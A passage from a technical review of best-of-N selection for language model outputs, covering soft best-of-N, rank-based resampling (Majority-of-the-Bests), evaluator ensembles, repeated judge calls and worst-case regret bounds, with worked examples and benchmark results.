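Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, studied the *regret* of both rules, meaning how far the expected true quality of the selected response falls short of the best possible. With scores and quality between 0 and 1 and a very large N, their upper bounds are

$$\text{soft best-of-N: }\ \sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta}\,\big(\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C}\big)+\frac{\log C}{\beta}$$

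$$\text{top-score selection: }\ \sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty}\,\big(\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C}\big)$$

C is the coverage coefficient for the best responses, and $\hat C$ is the same quantity for the responses that score highest. $\varepsilon_\beta$ is an average of the evaluator's squared errors that puts more weight on large errors as β grows. Near β = 0 it is the ordinary mean squared error, and $\varepsilon_\infty$ is the largest squared error on any response. The extra term for soft best-of-N comes from sometimes drawing a lower-scoring sample. If the evaluator makes no errors, only this term remains, and top-score selection has the better bound. If a few errors are very large, soft best-of-N can have the better bound.

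These bounds can be too loose to show whether soft best-of-N helps. In the 1 percent example, C is 2 and $\hat C$ is 100, so the bound for soft best-of-N is above 3 at every β, although regret cannot exceed 1. A tighter version of the argument uses the mean squared error for both rules. For soft best-of-N, it also replaces $\hat C$ with a measure of how far the draw concentrates on a few responses, $\mathbb{E}[e^{2\beta r}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]^2$. At β = 7 this measure is 2.2, and the bound falls to 0.88, compared with 3.1 for top-score selection. The true regrets are 0.10 for soft best-of-N and nearly 1 for top-score selection. Smoothing helps in this example because it keeps the selection from concentrating on the few responses that the evaluator overrates.

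Aminian and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model and two evaluators, using another language model's judgement as the true quality. With the weaker evaluator, quality declined at large N, and soft best-of-N reduced the decline.

### Finding the best β

Raising β moves probability from low-scoring samples to high-scoring ones. This raises expected quality as long as the samples that gain probability are better than those that lose it. Expected quality changes with β at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and score under the current selection probabilities, so the covariance is zero at the best β. In the ten-sample example, this happens at about β = 2.3, where the weighted average score is 0.63 both for the correct samples and for all ten.

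Khalaf and colleagues state this condition for score ranks between 0 and 1 and use it in a tuning procedure called HedgeTune. A developer collects responses whose true quality is known, perhaps because an expensive evaluator rated them, and converts their scores to ranks. HedgeTune then simulates the draw and searches for the β at which quality and rank are, on average, uncorrelated within a batch. If quality has a single peak as β varies, the search finds it. If higher-ranked responses are worse from the start and stay worse, the best choice is β = 0, which means ignoring the evaluator.

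A β tuned on ranks does not carry over to raw scores, because the same step in rank can be a large or small difference in score. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) avoids the problem of scale in voting by giving each sample a number of votes that depends on its rank.

HedgeTune can also tune N for top-score selection, or the average batch size for a variant called *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws one plus a Poisson number of samples, with Poisson mean μ, and returns the top-scoring one. If we measure scores by rank, the KL divergence of its output from the model's own distribution is at most 0.007 higher than that of the tilted distribution with the same average score. Best-of-Poisson therefore achieves nearly the same trade-off between score and divergence as soft best-of-N with a very large batch, and only μ needs tuning.

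Khalaf and colleagues first tested tuning on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They used the evaluator's score as the true quality, except among the highest scores, where they made quality fall as the score rose. When this reversal affected only the top 5 percent of scores, soft best-of-N with the best β achieved about 10 percent higher quality than top-score selection once N reached about 50.

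However, that comparison holds N fixed. A developer with enough labelled responses to tune β could instead use them to choose a smaller N. In the same experiments, tuning N also avoided the decline. Gui and colleagues' limit on N gained about as much as soft best-of-N on ranks.

The second test used evaluators trained on preference pairs with noise in 25 percent of the labels. When quality under top-score selection rose and then fell, soft best-of-N with a suitable β reached the peak and stayed there.

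The best β depends on how good the evaluator is, and Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, have a model simple enough to show how. The sampling model guesses a number, and the evaluator prefers guesses close to its own target, which may be wrong. Suppose the guesses follow a bell curve centred on the truth with standard deviation s, the evaluator's target is off by Δ, and the score is minus the squared distance to that target. With unlimited samples, top-score selection is best if Δ is below about 0.7s. Otherwise the best choice is

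$$\beta=\frac{1}{4\Delta^2-2s^2}$$

With s = 1 and Δ = 1, the best β is 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.75, compared with 1 for both a random guess and top-score selection. With Δ = 2, the best β is 0.07 and the error is 0.94, so a poor evaluator helps very little even when β is ideal. The plain average of many guesses would have an error near zero because this version assumes that the guesses are right on average, but that assumption doesn't help a single draw.

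Halder and Pehlevan saw the same pattern with language models on GSM8K. They gave the judging model either a simple or a detailed prompt. The detailed prompt made it a better judge and raised the best β. They regard these results only as qualitative support.

### A test with robots

In their November 2026 robot-control study, Khattar and colleagues tested soft best-of-N on simulated tasks with safety rules, such as not touching a person's hand. At each decision, a robot-control model proposed 75 short movements, and a physics simulator scored them for safety and progress. The researchers put one of three errors into the scoring simulator and ran each of 60 tasks ten times. Without selection, the robot finished safely 43.8 percent of the time and broke a safety rule 10.3 percent of the time. With an accurate simulator, top-score selection raised the rate of safe finishes to 49.8 percent and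 lowered the rate of violations to 4.5 percent.

| Simulator error | Top score: finished safely | Top score: broke a rule | Soft best-of-N: finished safely | Soft best-of-N: broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% (β = 2) | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% (β = 16) | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% (β = 8) | 7.2% |

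The researchers call the improvement modest, and no single β was best on both measures for every error. The evidence is also weaker than it appears in the table. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so if the runs were independent, a gain of four points would have a margin of error of almost six. The researchers also tried four values of β, and reporting the better ones for each error slightly inflates the gains through the winner's curse.

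The successful settings were still quite selective. The researchers divided the scores by their typical spread within a batch, so at β = 8, a movement that scores one typical spread above another is about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* extends HedgeTune to several scores at once, using a small set of samples with known quality to find a weight for each score. The robot researchers also used this approach to reweight safety and progress. On one group of tasks near people, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion rose from 68 percent under ordinary soft best-of-N to 86 percent. Over all 57 tasks kept out of tuning, it rose only from 52.3 to 53.9 percent, and with an arm that responded too weakly it fell from 54.2 to 48.8 percent. They had tuned the weights for those two errors on just three tasks, which may be too few.

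Neither method can correct an error that makes a dangerous movement look safe. Under position noise, the researchers picked the movement with the most progress among those the simulator predicted to be safe. The chosen movement actually broke a rule in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75.

### Adapting to the top scores

Instead of one β for every question, a developer can change the shape of the weights from question to question. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and use the weight

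$$w(r)=\big(1+(\alpha-1)\,\beta r\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-N. At α = 2 it is 1 + βr, which favors high scores much less strongly. A sample that scores 1.0 is then at most twice as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5, however large β gets.

The method sets α from the K highest scores, where K is about $\sqrt N$. With $r_{(i)}$ as the i-th highest score, it computes

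$$\hat\kappa=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}},\qquad \alpha=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}$$

where $\kappa_0$ is a constant that the developer chooses. A large $\hat\kappa$ means that the top scores lie close to the maximum compared with the next score down. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, which is a different meaning from the usual one of rare but extreme errors.

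In the ten-sample example, K is 3, and C's score of 0.95 raises $\hat\kappa$ to 0.83. With $\kappa_0$ = 0.1, a value from one of the paper's experiments, α is 1.89. At β = 20, C's chance of selection then falls from 99 to 18 percent, and A's rises from 1 to 46 percent. But the calculation uses only the scores, so C's chance would have fallen just as much if C had been the one correct answer.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method with up to 1,024 samples on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using three sampling models and four evaluators. In many of these combinations, accuracy under top-score selection and soft best-of-N eventually fell as the number of samples grew. Accuracy with the cautious weights stopped improving early. The adaptive rule generally reached higher accuracy than the cautious weights without the later fall. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate $\hat\kappa$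 is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and that their formula for α is a rule of thumb.

The method is appealing because it sets α without labelled answers, though choosing β and $\kappa_0$ well still takes some validation. One reason for caution is that in Gui and colleagues' data, a related measure, the spread of the top scores, did not predict where selection would fail.

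## Does ensemble learning explain the advantage of pooling?

Ensemble learning combines many imperfect predictors into one. Averaging removes the part of the error that varies between predictors and leaves the part they all share. This explains much of the advantage of pooling samples, because top-score selection often returns different answers for different batches. It also explains why pooling evaluators, or asking one evaluator several times, helps less reliably.

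### Bagging

A decision tree classifies a case through a series of simple questions, and it can change a great deal when a few cases in its training data change. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) used this instability to reduce errors. From one data set, Breiman made 50 new ones of the same size by picking cases at random with replacement, so that a case could appear several times or not at all. Statisticians call this the *bootstrap*, and *bagging* is short for "bootstrap aggregating". Breiman then trained a tree on each new data set and let the 50 trees vote. On eleven data sets, the vote made between 6 and 77 percent fewer errors than a single tree.

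When the prediction is a number, the reason is simple. Let φ be the prediction of a tree trained on a random data set, $\bar\varphi$ the average of φ over many such data sets, and y the true value. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\varphi)^2\big]=(y-\bar\varphi)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\varphi)$$

Averaging removes the variance and leaves the squared error of the average prediction. If the prediction φ hardly varies, averaging helps very little, and Breiman found that bagging can make stable methods slightly worse.

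Voting has no such guarantee. In one of Breiman's examples, a case belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9, and the predictor chooses class 1 only 60 percent of the time. A single prediction is right 58 percent of the time, while a vote over many predictions always chooses class 1 and is right 90 percent of the time. But if the predictor chose class 2 more often than class 1, voting would reduce accuracy, as it does for samples with a negative vote margin.

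Top-score selection is unstable. In the ten-sample example, deleting the single sample C changes the answer from C to A. Rakhsha and colleagues found that for each of about 175 of 500 mathematics questions, the top-scoring of 64 samples was correct in between 10 and 90 percent of batches.

A score-weighted vote is more stable than top-score selection because one sample changes an answer's total only a little. The textbook chapter *Random Forests* notes that bagging doesn't change linear estimates such as an average. If we resampled the ten samples many times and averaged the score totals, the answers would rank in the same order. Bagging could therefore help top-score selection much more than it could help the weighted vote.

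### The error that averaging leaves

Suppose we average n errors, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

$$\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

The second term vanishes as n grows, but ρσ² remains. At ρ = 0.5, for example, even an unlimited number of predictors only halves the variance, which reduces the typical error by 29 percent. The formula is another form of the earlier result that correlated votes are equivalent to a smaller number of independent votes. It omits any bias common to all the predictors.

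*Random Forests* puts the correlation between bootstrapped trees at about 0.05 or lower, so averaging 200 trees leaves about 5.5 percent of a single tree's variance. Random forests lower the correlation further by letting each split consider only a random subset of the variables. On a spam-filtering task, this reduced the error rate from 5.4 percent with plain bagging to 4.9 percent.

Language models are much more alike. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a correlation of 0.80 between the rates at which Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B solved individual mathematics problems. Mixing samples from the two models raised the success rate by 1.6 points. It would have raised the rate by 5 points if their failures had been independent.

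### Majority-of-the-Bests

Rakhsha and colleagues apply the bootstrap to the samples themselves. Their method, Majority-of-the-Bests, has four steps:

1. Draw N samples from the language model and score them.
2. Pick m of the N at random, with replacement, and note the final answer of the one with the highest score.
3. Repeat the second step many times, for instance 10,000.
4. Return the answer that won most often.

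The repetition requires no further calls to either model, and a formula can replace it. Rank the samples from the lowest score (1) to the highest (N). The sample at rank k wins if all m picks have rank k or lower and at least one of them is k itself, which has probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m$$

In the ten-sample example, the five B samples have ranks 1 to 5, the four A samples have ranks 6 to 9, and C has rank 10. With m = 3, C wins with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27 percent, and A wins with probability 0.9³ − 0.5³ = 60 percent.

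| m | A (correct) | B | C | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% | B |
| 3 | 60% | 12.5% | 27% | A |
| 6 | 52% | 2% | 47% | A |
| 7 | 47% | 1% | 52% | C |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% | 65% | C |

When m = 1, the method is a majority vote. When m = N, it is the same as top-score selection, because the top-scoring sample appears in at least 63 percent of the resamples and wins whenever it appears. For large N, the method already matches top-score selection once m exceeds about 0.69N.

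The value of m also matters because it is hard to estimate from a small batch how often the model produces rare samples. If one sample in ten is C, the model might produce such samples 10 percent of the time or 1 percent. In new batches of ten, C would win 65 percent of the time in the first case and under 10 percent in the second. With m = 3, C would lose in either case.

Rakhsha and colleagues suggest setting m to the square root of N, which gives 3 for ten samples. They also offer an automatic method, which tries a series of values, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the two consecutive values between which the winning probabilities change least. In our example these are 5 and 4, and A wins at both. The two methods worked about equally well in their experiments.

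A simpler design would split the batch into separate groups of m and take a vote among the group winners, but each sample would then take part in only one contest. Resampling uses every sample many times, and in the paper's tests it gave higher final accuracy and a better estimate of how often each answer would win.

The formula shows that Majority-of-the-Bests is a weighted vote whose weights depend only on rank, so the zero point and unit of the scores don't matter. The top-scoring sample has a weight of about m/N. With 128 samples and m = 11, it supplies 8 percent of the total weight, compared with 0.8 percent in a majority vote.

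This protection weakens if m keeps growing with N. In the example where 1 percent of the samples are wrong but outscore every correct one, the correct answer would normally win about 90 percent of the resamples from a batch of 100 with m = 10. But at m = 69, which the square-root rule reaches near N = 4,800, the overrated samples win more than half. If they all give the same wrong answer, the method returns it. A developer who suspects such a fault could keep m fixed. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the resampled distribution approaches the true distribution of winners as the batch grows, provided m grows more slowly than N, but the most frequent winner can still be wrong.

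Their formula for one kind of noise shows when Majority-of-the-Bests has an advantage. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right 30 percent of the time. The evaluator gives correct samples 1 point and wrong ones 0, plus a random error that follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. With unlimited samples, top-score selection is right 54 percent of the time. Majority-of-the-Bests is always right, because the correct answer wins slightly more than half of the contests. A majority vote is always wrong. A score-weighted vote is also always wrong, because correct samples average 2 points and wrong ones average 1, and 0.3 × 2 is less than 0.7 × 1. If the average error is 2 instead, top-score selection is right 41 percent of the time and all three votes are always wrong.

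### Thirty comparisons

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the rules on all thirty combinations of three sampling models, two evaluators and five sets of 500 questions. For each question, they generated 512 samples and divided them into four batches of 128. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where MoB stands for Majority-of-the-Bests.

| Test | Majority vote | ArmoRM: top score | ArmoRM: weighted | ArmoRM: MoB | GRM: top score | GRM: weighted | GRM: MoB |
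|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.7% | 51.6% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 56.7% | 63.6% | 64.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 63.0% | 61.4% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 64.1% | 60.1% | 69.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 50.3% | 49.7% | 57.7% | 57.4% | 53.1% | 49.8% | 60.8% |
| GSM8K | 88.2% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 91.8% | 87.2% | 77.8% | 90.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 77.8% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 78.1% | 36.4% | 78.5% |

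Majority-of-the-Bests with the automatic m beat the majority vote in all thirty combinations. It beat the weighted vote in 27 and tied in one. It beat top-score selection in 23 and tied in two, and the paper's count of 25 improvements includes those ties. Its five losses to top-score selection were each by less than a point.

On MATH-500 with ArmoRM as the evaluator, Majority-of-the-Bests and the weighted vote both gained 11 points over top-score selection. Most of that improvement therefore came from pooling, and the pooling method mattered little. The choice of evaluator mattered more. With Skywork V2, a newer evaluator, the weighted vote beat Majority-of-the-Bests in five of fifteen further comparisons, by up to 3.5 points. Majority-of-the-Bests still beat top-score selection in 14 of those 15 cases.

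Majority-of-the-Bests differs from top-score selection in two ways. It holds contests among m samples instead of N, which loses some good but rare answers, and it returns the most frequent winner instead of a random one. Rakhsha and colleagues measured both effects on groups of questions. The smaller contests did the most harm when the evaluator was accurate and the model seldom found the correct answer. For example, if one sample in 100 is correct and has the highest score, it wins only 9.6 percent of contests with m = 10. The method gained most on questions where the correct answer won more often than any other answer but was far from certain to win.

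### The weighted vote's worst result

The weighted vote did very badly on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, when GRM was the evaluator. For samples from Qwen2.5-3B, it was right 54.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the majority vote and 77.7 percent for top-score selection. It did even worse with the other two sampling models, scoring 49.8 percent for Gemma-2-9B and 36.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. With the other evaluators, it stayed within about a percentage point of the majority vote.

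The paper gives no cause. The most likely one is that GRM gave many samples negative scores. Majority voting and top-score selection both worked well, so the vote counts and the order of the scores were evidently good, and the problem must come from adding the scores. If scores are negative, each extra vote lowers an answer's total, and the weighted vote favours rare answers. Subtracting 1 from every score in the ten-sample example gives totals of −1.50 for A, −3.00 for B and −0.05 for C, so C wins with a single vote.

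GRM learned from preference pairs, which don't determine the zero point of its scores. Ray2333's model card for a closely related evaluator includes sample code that uses the network's raw output as the score, without converting it to a scale from 0 to 1. Scores can therefore be negative, but the card lists no actual scores, and checking the explanation would require the scores from the experiment. Majority-of-the-Bests used the same scores and was right 77.4 percent of the time with Qwen2.5-3B, as we would expect from a rule that uses only the order of the scores.

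### Pooling evaluators

Resampling cannot correct a score. It only changes whether C is included, and C's score stays at 0.95. Several evaluators might score C differently, and averaging their scores would then reduce the error.

How much averaging several evaluators' scores helps depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. The table shows how far the selected sample's quality lies above the model's average when the sample with the highest average score is chosen from 100. As in the earlier case, quality and each evaluator's error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point.

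| Number of evaluators | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 2.51 | 2.05 |

With correlated errors, five evaluators already give most of the gain that any number could.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was an early test. It used the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large evaluator supplies the "true" quality, and drew up to 12,500 samples for each of 1,000 prompts. It combined the small evaluators' scores by taking the average, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the evaluators disagreed. A combination almost always did better than a single evaluator. With the lowest score or the penalty, quality did not fall as the number of samples grew. With the plain average, it still fell when 25 percent of the training labels were wrong, perhaps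 because evaluators that learn from the same wrong labels make the same mistakes.

Ensembles did less well when the researchers used the combined score to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Using either the lowest score or the penalty reduced overoptimization, but stopping it completely also required a second, small penalty for moving away from the original model.

Training several evaluators takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a design that needs less, one network with three outputs that each produce a score. In reinforcement learning, it did about as well as three separately trained evaluators. We might expect the three outputs to share more errors than separate evaluators do, because they share nearly the whole network. Perhaps the separate evaluators were not very independent either, but the reported results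 don't settle this.

Pooling many different evaluators doesn't always help. Iyengar examined Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many weak evaluators. On MATH-500, selecting by Weaver's score was right 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for selecting by language-model judges. On GPQA, it was right only about 43 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 percent for a single call to one judge.

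### Asking again

A developer can also ask the same evaluator, or a similar one, about the same sample several times. Iyengar analysed this for evaluators that only accept or reject. The system draws many samples, keeps those that the evaluator accepts, and returns one of them at random. If the model is right with probability p, and the evaluator accepts a correct sample with probability T and a wrong one with probability F, the success rate approaches

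$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}$$

as the number of samples grows. If the system instead takes a majority vote over several calls for each sample, T and F both change. The repeated calls lower this limit exactly when they raise F by a larger factor than T.

Iyengar constructed an example with p = 0.4. The evaluator always accepts 90 percent of the correct samples and always rejects the other 10 percent. Of the wrong samples, 60 percent are convincing and pass each call with probability 0.75, while the rest pass with probability 0.05. A single call gives T = 0.9 and F = 0.47, so the limit is 0.561. In a majority vote over many calls, every convincing wrong sample passes, so F rises to 0.6. T stays at 0.9, and the limit falls to 0.500.

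Repeated calls still provide useful information in this example, but the majority rule wastes it. Each correct sample passes either always or never, while no wrong sample passes more than 75 percent of the time. If the system accepted only samples that passed all nine calls, the limit would rise to 0.93. Requiring unanimity here works much like using the lowest score in an ensemble.

Unanimity can also be the wrong choice. In another of Iyengar's examples, every correct sample passes each call with probability 0.6, and the wrong samples behave as before. A majority vote over many calls then accepts all the correct samples and raises the limit from 0.460 to 0.526. Requiring nine acceptances out of nine would lower it to about 0.13, since correct samples would almost never pass all nine calls. To choose the threshold, a developer needs labelled samples that the evaluator has judged several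 times.

With real judges, Iyengar found no measurable harm from the majority rule. The data covered eight language-model judges and solutions by Llama-3.1-70B, and each call went to a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1 to 95.5 percent. This lowered the limit on 61 percent of the questions, but the average limit hardly changed, and measured success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. A third of the wrong answers had each been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further calls mostly repeated the same mistakes.

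On GPQA, nine calls reduced the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the rate for correct ones. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples and by 4.8 points with 64.

These gains don't account for the extra calls. Iyengar also compared ways of splitting a fixed budget between samples and judge calls, counting each call the same as a new sample. On MATH-500, one call per sample came within 0.1 points of the best plan, and nine calls fell 1.7 points short. On GPQA, one call fell 2.6 points short and nine fell 3.8 points short, so the best number was in between. On MATH-500, then, a developer does better to generate more samples than to judge each one more times. The experiment didn't include a vote on the final answers, which might have changed the best split.

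### Weighting the evaluators

A plain average gives every evaluator the same influence, which the learned weights of *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* avoid. With $s_i(y)$ as the score that evaluator i gives response y, and $w_i$ as its weight, the method aims to return y with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\,s_i(y)\Big)$$

Statisticians call this kind of combination a *logarithmic opinion pool*. The sampling model counts as one of the evaluators, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gives the response. In practice, the method draws a batch from the sampling model and selects from it as soft best-of-N does. It also corrects for the model's probabilities having already affected which responses are in the batch.

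The method can give an evaluator a negative weight, which means it counts the evaluator's choice of an option as evidence against that option. The researchers tested this on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science test with pictures, using an artificial evaluator whose accuracy they could set. The evaluator got a negative weight when it picked the correct option less than about 40 percent of the time, which is roughly the rate of random guessing on this test. A version of the method without negative weights could only ignore the evaluator in those cases.

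When evaluators' errors are correlated, the best weight for one of them can be negative, even if that evaluator is right on average. Suppose the errors of two evaluators have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8. Averaging the two scores gives an error variance of 2.05, about twice that of the better evaluator alone. The best weights are 4/3 for the better evaluator and −1/3 for the worse one, which reduce the variance to 0.8. The worse evaluator's score contains much of the error they share, so subtracting a fraction of that score cancels part of the shared error.

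The researchers then had four small language models score one another's solutions to GSM8K problems, and used 200 labelled problems to set the weights for pooling the scores. The weighted pool tended to do better than any single evaluator or the plain sum of the scores. Always returning the response with the highest pooled score did better still. When Gemma-3-1B wrote the solutions, its own score got a weight near zero, while the score from Phi-3.5 Mini, the strongest of the four, got a weight of 33.9.

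With a single sample, Phi-3.5 Mini solved 81.5 percent of the problems and Gemma-3-1B solved 43.7 percent. A developer who can run Phi-3.5 Mini as an evaluator could therefore have it answer the questions itself. When Phi-3.5 Mini wrote the solutions, all the selection methods gave only slight improvements, and their results differed by only a few points.

Learned weights also depend on the sampling model. Gemma-3-1B's weight was −9.44 when Qwen2-1.5B wrote the solutions and +4.65 when Phi-3.5 Mini wrote them. Iyengar found a related problem with fixed thresholds. For 16 of 19 evaluators, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set the thresholds separately for each model.

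## What can be proved about each rule in the worst case?

Worst-case theorems limit how much quality a selection rule can lose when we know only the evaluator's average accuracy and how rare good answers are. They assume the evaluator's errors fall wherever they do the most harm. Top-score selection and voting can both fail badly on average quality in very large batches, while a rule that combines them comes close to the best possible. If the measure is instead how often the chosen response beats another one, top-score selection is itself close to the best possible, provided the developer chooses the number of samples, N, well.

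### Regret, evaluator error and coverage

Let q(y) be the true quality of a response y and r(y) its score, both between 0 and 1, and let P(y) be the model's probability of writing it. Regret, the quality a rule loses, is now measured against a target π*, such as always giving the correct answer:

$$\text{regret}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[q(y)]-\mathbb{E}[q(\hat y)]$$

Here ŷ is the response that the rule returns. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, relate regret to the mean squared error ε² and the coverage coefficient C from the first section:

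$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[(r(y)-q(y))^2\big],\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{P(y)}\right]$$

The first average is taken over the model's ordinary samples, so the evaluator can be badly wrong about responses the model rarely writes even when ε is small. If several responses are correct and the target draws them in the same proportions as the model, C is 1 divided by their total probability under the model.

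When ε = 0.02 and C = 10, the evaluator is unusually accurate and the correct answer has probability 0.1. A worst-case opponent knows the selection rule and can choose any probabilities, scores and true qualities consistent with these values.

### What no rule can avoid

Huang and colleagues prove that when C is at least 16, the opponent can make any rule lose at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$$

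Di and colleagues prove a similar result that also covers smaller C. In the simplest case of their argument, the model gives each of two answers 10 percent of the time, and the evaluator scores both 1. One has a true quality of 1 and the other 0.937. All other samples have quality 0 and score 0. The mean squared error, ε², is 0.1 × 0.063² ≈ 0.0004.

The samples and scores contain no information about which of the two answers is better. Whichever one a rule favours, the opponent can make it the worse one, so the rule loses at least 0.032, half of 0.063. Drawing more samples doesn't reduce this minimum loss, which is therefore of the order of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, or about 0.06 here. To halve it, a developer needs an evaluator with half the error or a model that finds the correct answer four times as often.

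### Top-score selection in large batches

Any one response can win only if it is among the N samples, so top-score selection makes it at most N times as likely as it was under the model. The mean squared error on the selected response is therefore at most Nε², and the average error at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. When N is well above C, Huang and colleagues bound the regret, up to a constant factor, by

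$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term covers batches with no good response, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term covers overrated responses, and it increases with N.

Di and colleagues construct questions that show this growth can occur, with top-score selection losing on the order of min(1, $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$). With ε = 0.02, this expression is 0.2 at N = 100 and reaches 1, the most a rule can lose, at N = 2,500.

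These figures leave out constant factors, but exact examples give similar values. In both examples here, the mean squared error is 0.0004. First, suppose 1 percent of samples have a true value of 0.8 but score 1, just above the correct answer. A batch of 100 contains at least one of them 63 percent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.13. Now suppose instead that one sample in 2,500 is worthless but scores 1. The expected loss is then 0.63 at N = 2,500 and 0.98 at N = 10,000.

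With the best N, the bound is of order $(C\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon))^{1/3}$, or 0.25 in our example. Huang and colleagues show that for some questions no choice of N does better than order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the floor is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Reducing the evaluator's error by a factor of 1,000 would therefore lower the floor by a factor of 1,000 but the bound by a factor of only about 100.

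The gap arises only when response quality comes in degrees. If every response is either right or wrong, top-score selection with N near C log(1/ε), about 39 here, has a regret of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, or 0.125, which matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. On such questions, top-score selection is nearly as good as any other rule, and the difficulty is in choosing N.

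### Voting with a perfect evaluator

Voting can fail at any large N even if the evaluator makes no errors. Di and colleagues prove this for plain and weighted votes with an example in which wrong answers are more common than the correct one and earn half credit. With C = 10, suppose the correct answer has probability 0.1, a half-right answer has probability 0.4, and the remaining samples earn no credit. In a score-weighted vote, probability times score is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the correct answer and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for the half-right answer, so the half-right answer wins and the regret is 0.5. With 44 samples, top-score selection would return the correct answer 99 percent of the time.

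Di and colleagues also consider the case where a rule submits k answers and only the best one counts. Voting can still fail, because the opponent can supply k half-right answers that are each more common than the correct one.

The theorem's result for plain voting restates what a negative vote margin implies. Its result for weighted voting depends on partial credit, so the example doesn't apply to mathematics problems marked only right or wrong, where a perfect evaluator scores every wrong answer 0.

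Steeper weights also reduce the damage. With weights $e^{\beta r}$ and a perfect evaluator, an answer that outvotes the correct one in a very large batch is at most log(C − 1)/β worse, which is 0.11 for C = 10 and β = 20. But with an imperfect evaluator, steep weights give overrated samples more influence.

### Best-of-Majority

Di and colleagues' own rule, *Best-of-Majority*, uses the vote count to decide which scores to trust:

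1. Draw N samples and count how often each answer occurs.
2. Drop every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold α.
3. Return the remaining answer with the highest score.

The threshold works because the evaluator cannot be very wrong about a common answer without raising its average error. If an answer has probability p and the evaluator misjudges it by Δr, that answer alone contributes p × Δr² to ε². Hence

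$$\Delta r\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt p}$$

| Probability of the answer | Largest possible error when ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.063 |
| 2.5% | 0.126 |
| 1% | 0.2 |
| 0.04% | 1 |

Top-score selection goes wrong in large batches because it can select the answers in the last row. Best-of-Majority drops those answers no matter how many samples the developer draws.

With α = 3/(4C), Di and colleagues prove that

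$$\text{regret}\le\varepsilon_c+\sqrt{4C\varepsilon^2}+5C\,e^{-N/(32C)}$$

where $\varepsilon_c$ is the evaluator's error on the correct answer. The last term covers batches in which the observed shares are misleading. In our example α is 7.5 percent, the first term is at most 0.063 and the second is 0.126, so the regret is at most about 0.19 in a large batch. This matches the floor apart from a constant factor, and the bound never gets worse as N grows. The proof's constants are cautious, though. It takes about 2,700 samples to bring the last term below 0.01.

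Setting α this way requires knowing how rare the correct answer is. If the threshold is too high, the rule discards the correct answer no matter how many samples are drawn.

The researchers tested the rule with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and a 7-billion-parameter evaluator trained on mathematics. They drew 500 samples per problem, or 2,000 on GSM8K, and tried five thresholds between 0.3 and 1.5 percent.

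| Test | Majority vote | Top score | Best-of-Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.4% | 83.6% | 86.0–87.4% |
| GSM8K | 82.7% | 83.6% | 85.3–86.2% |
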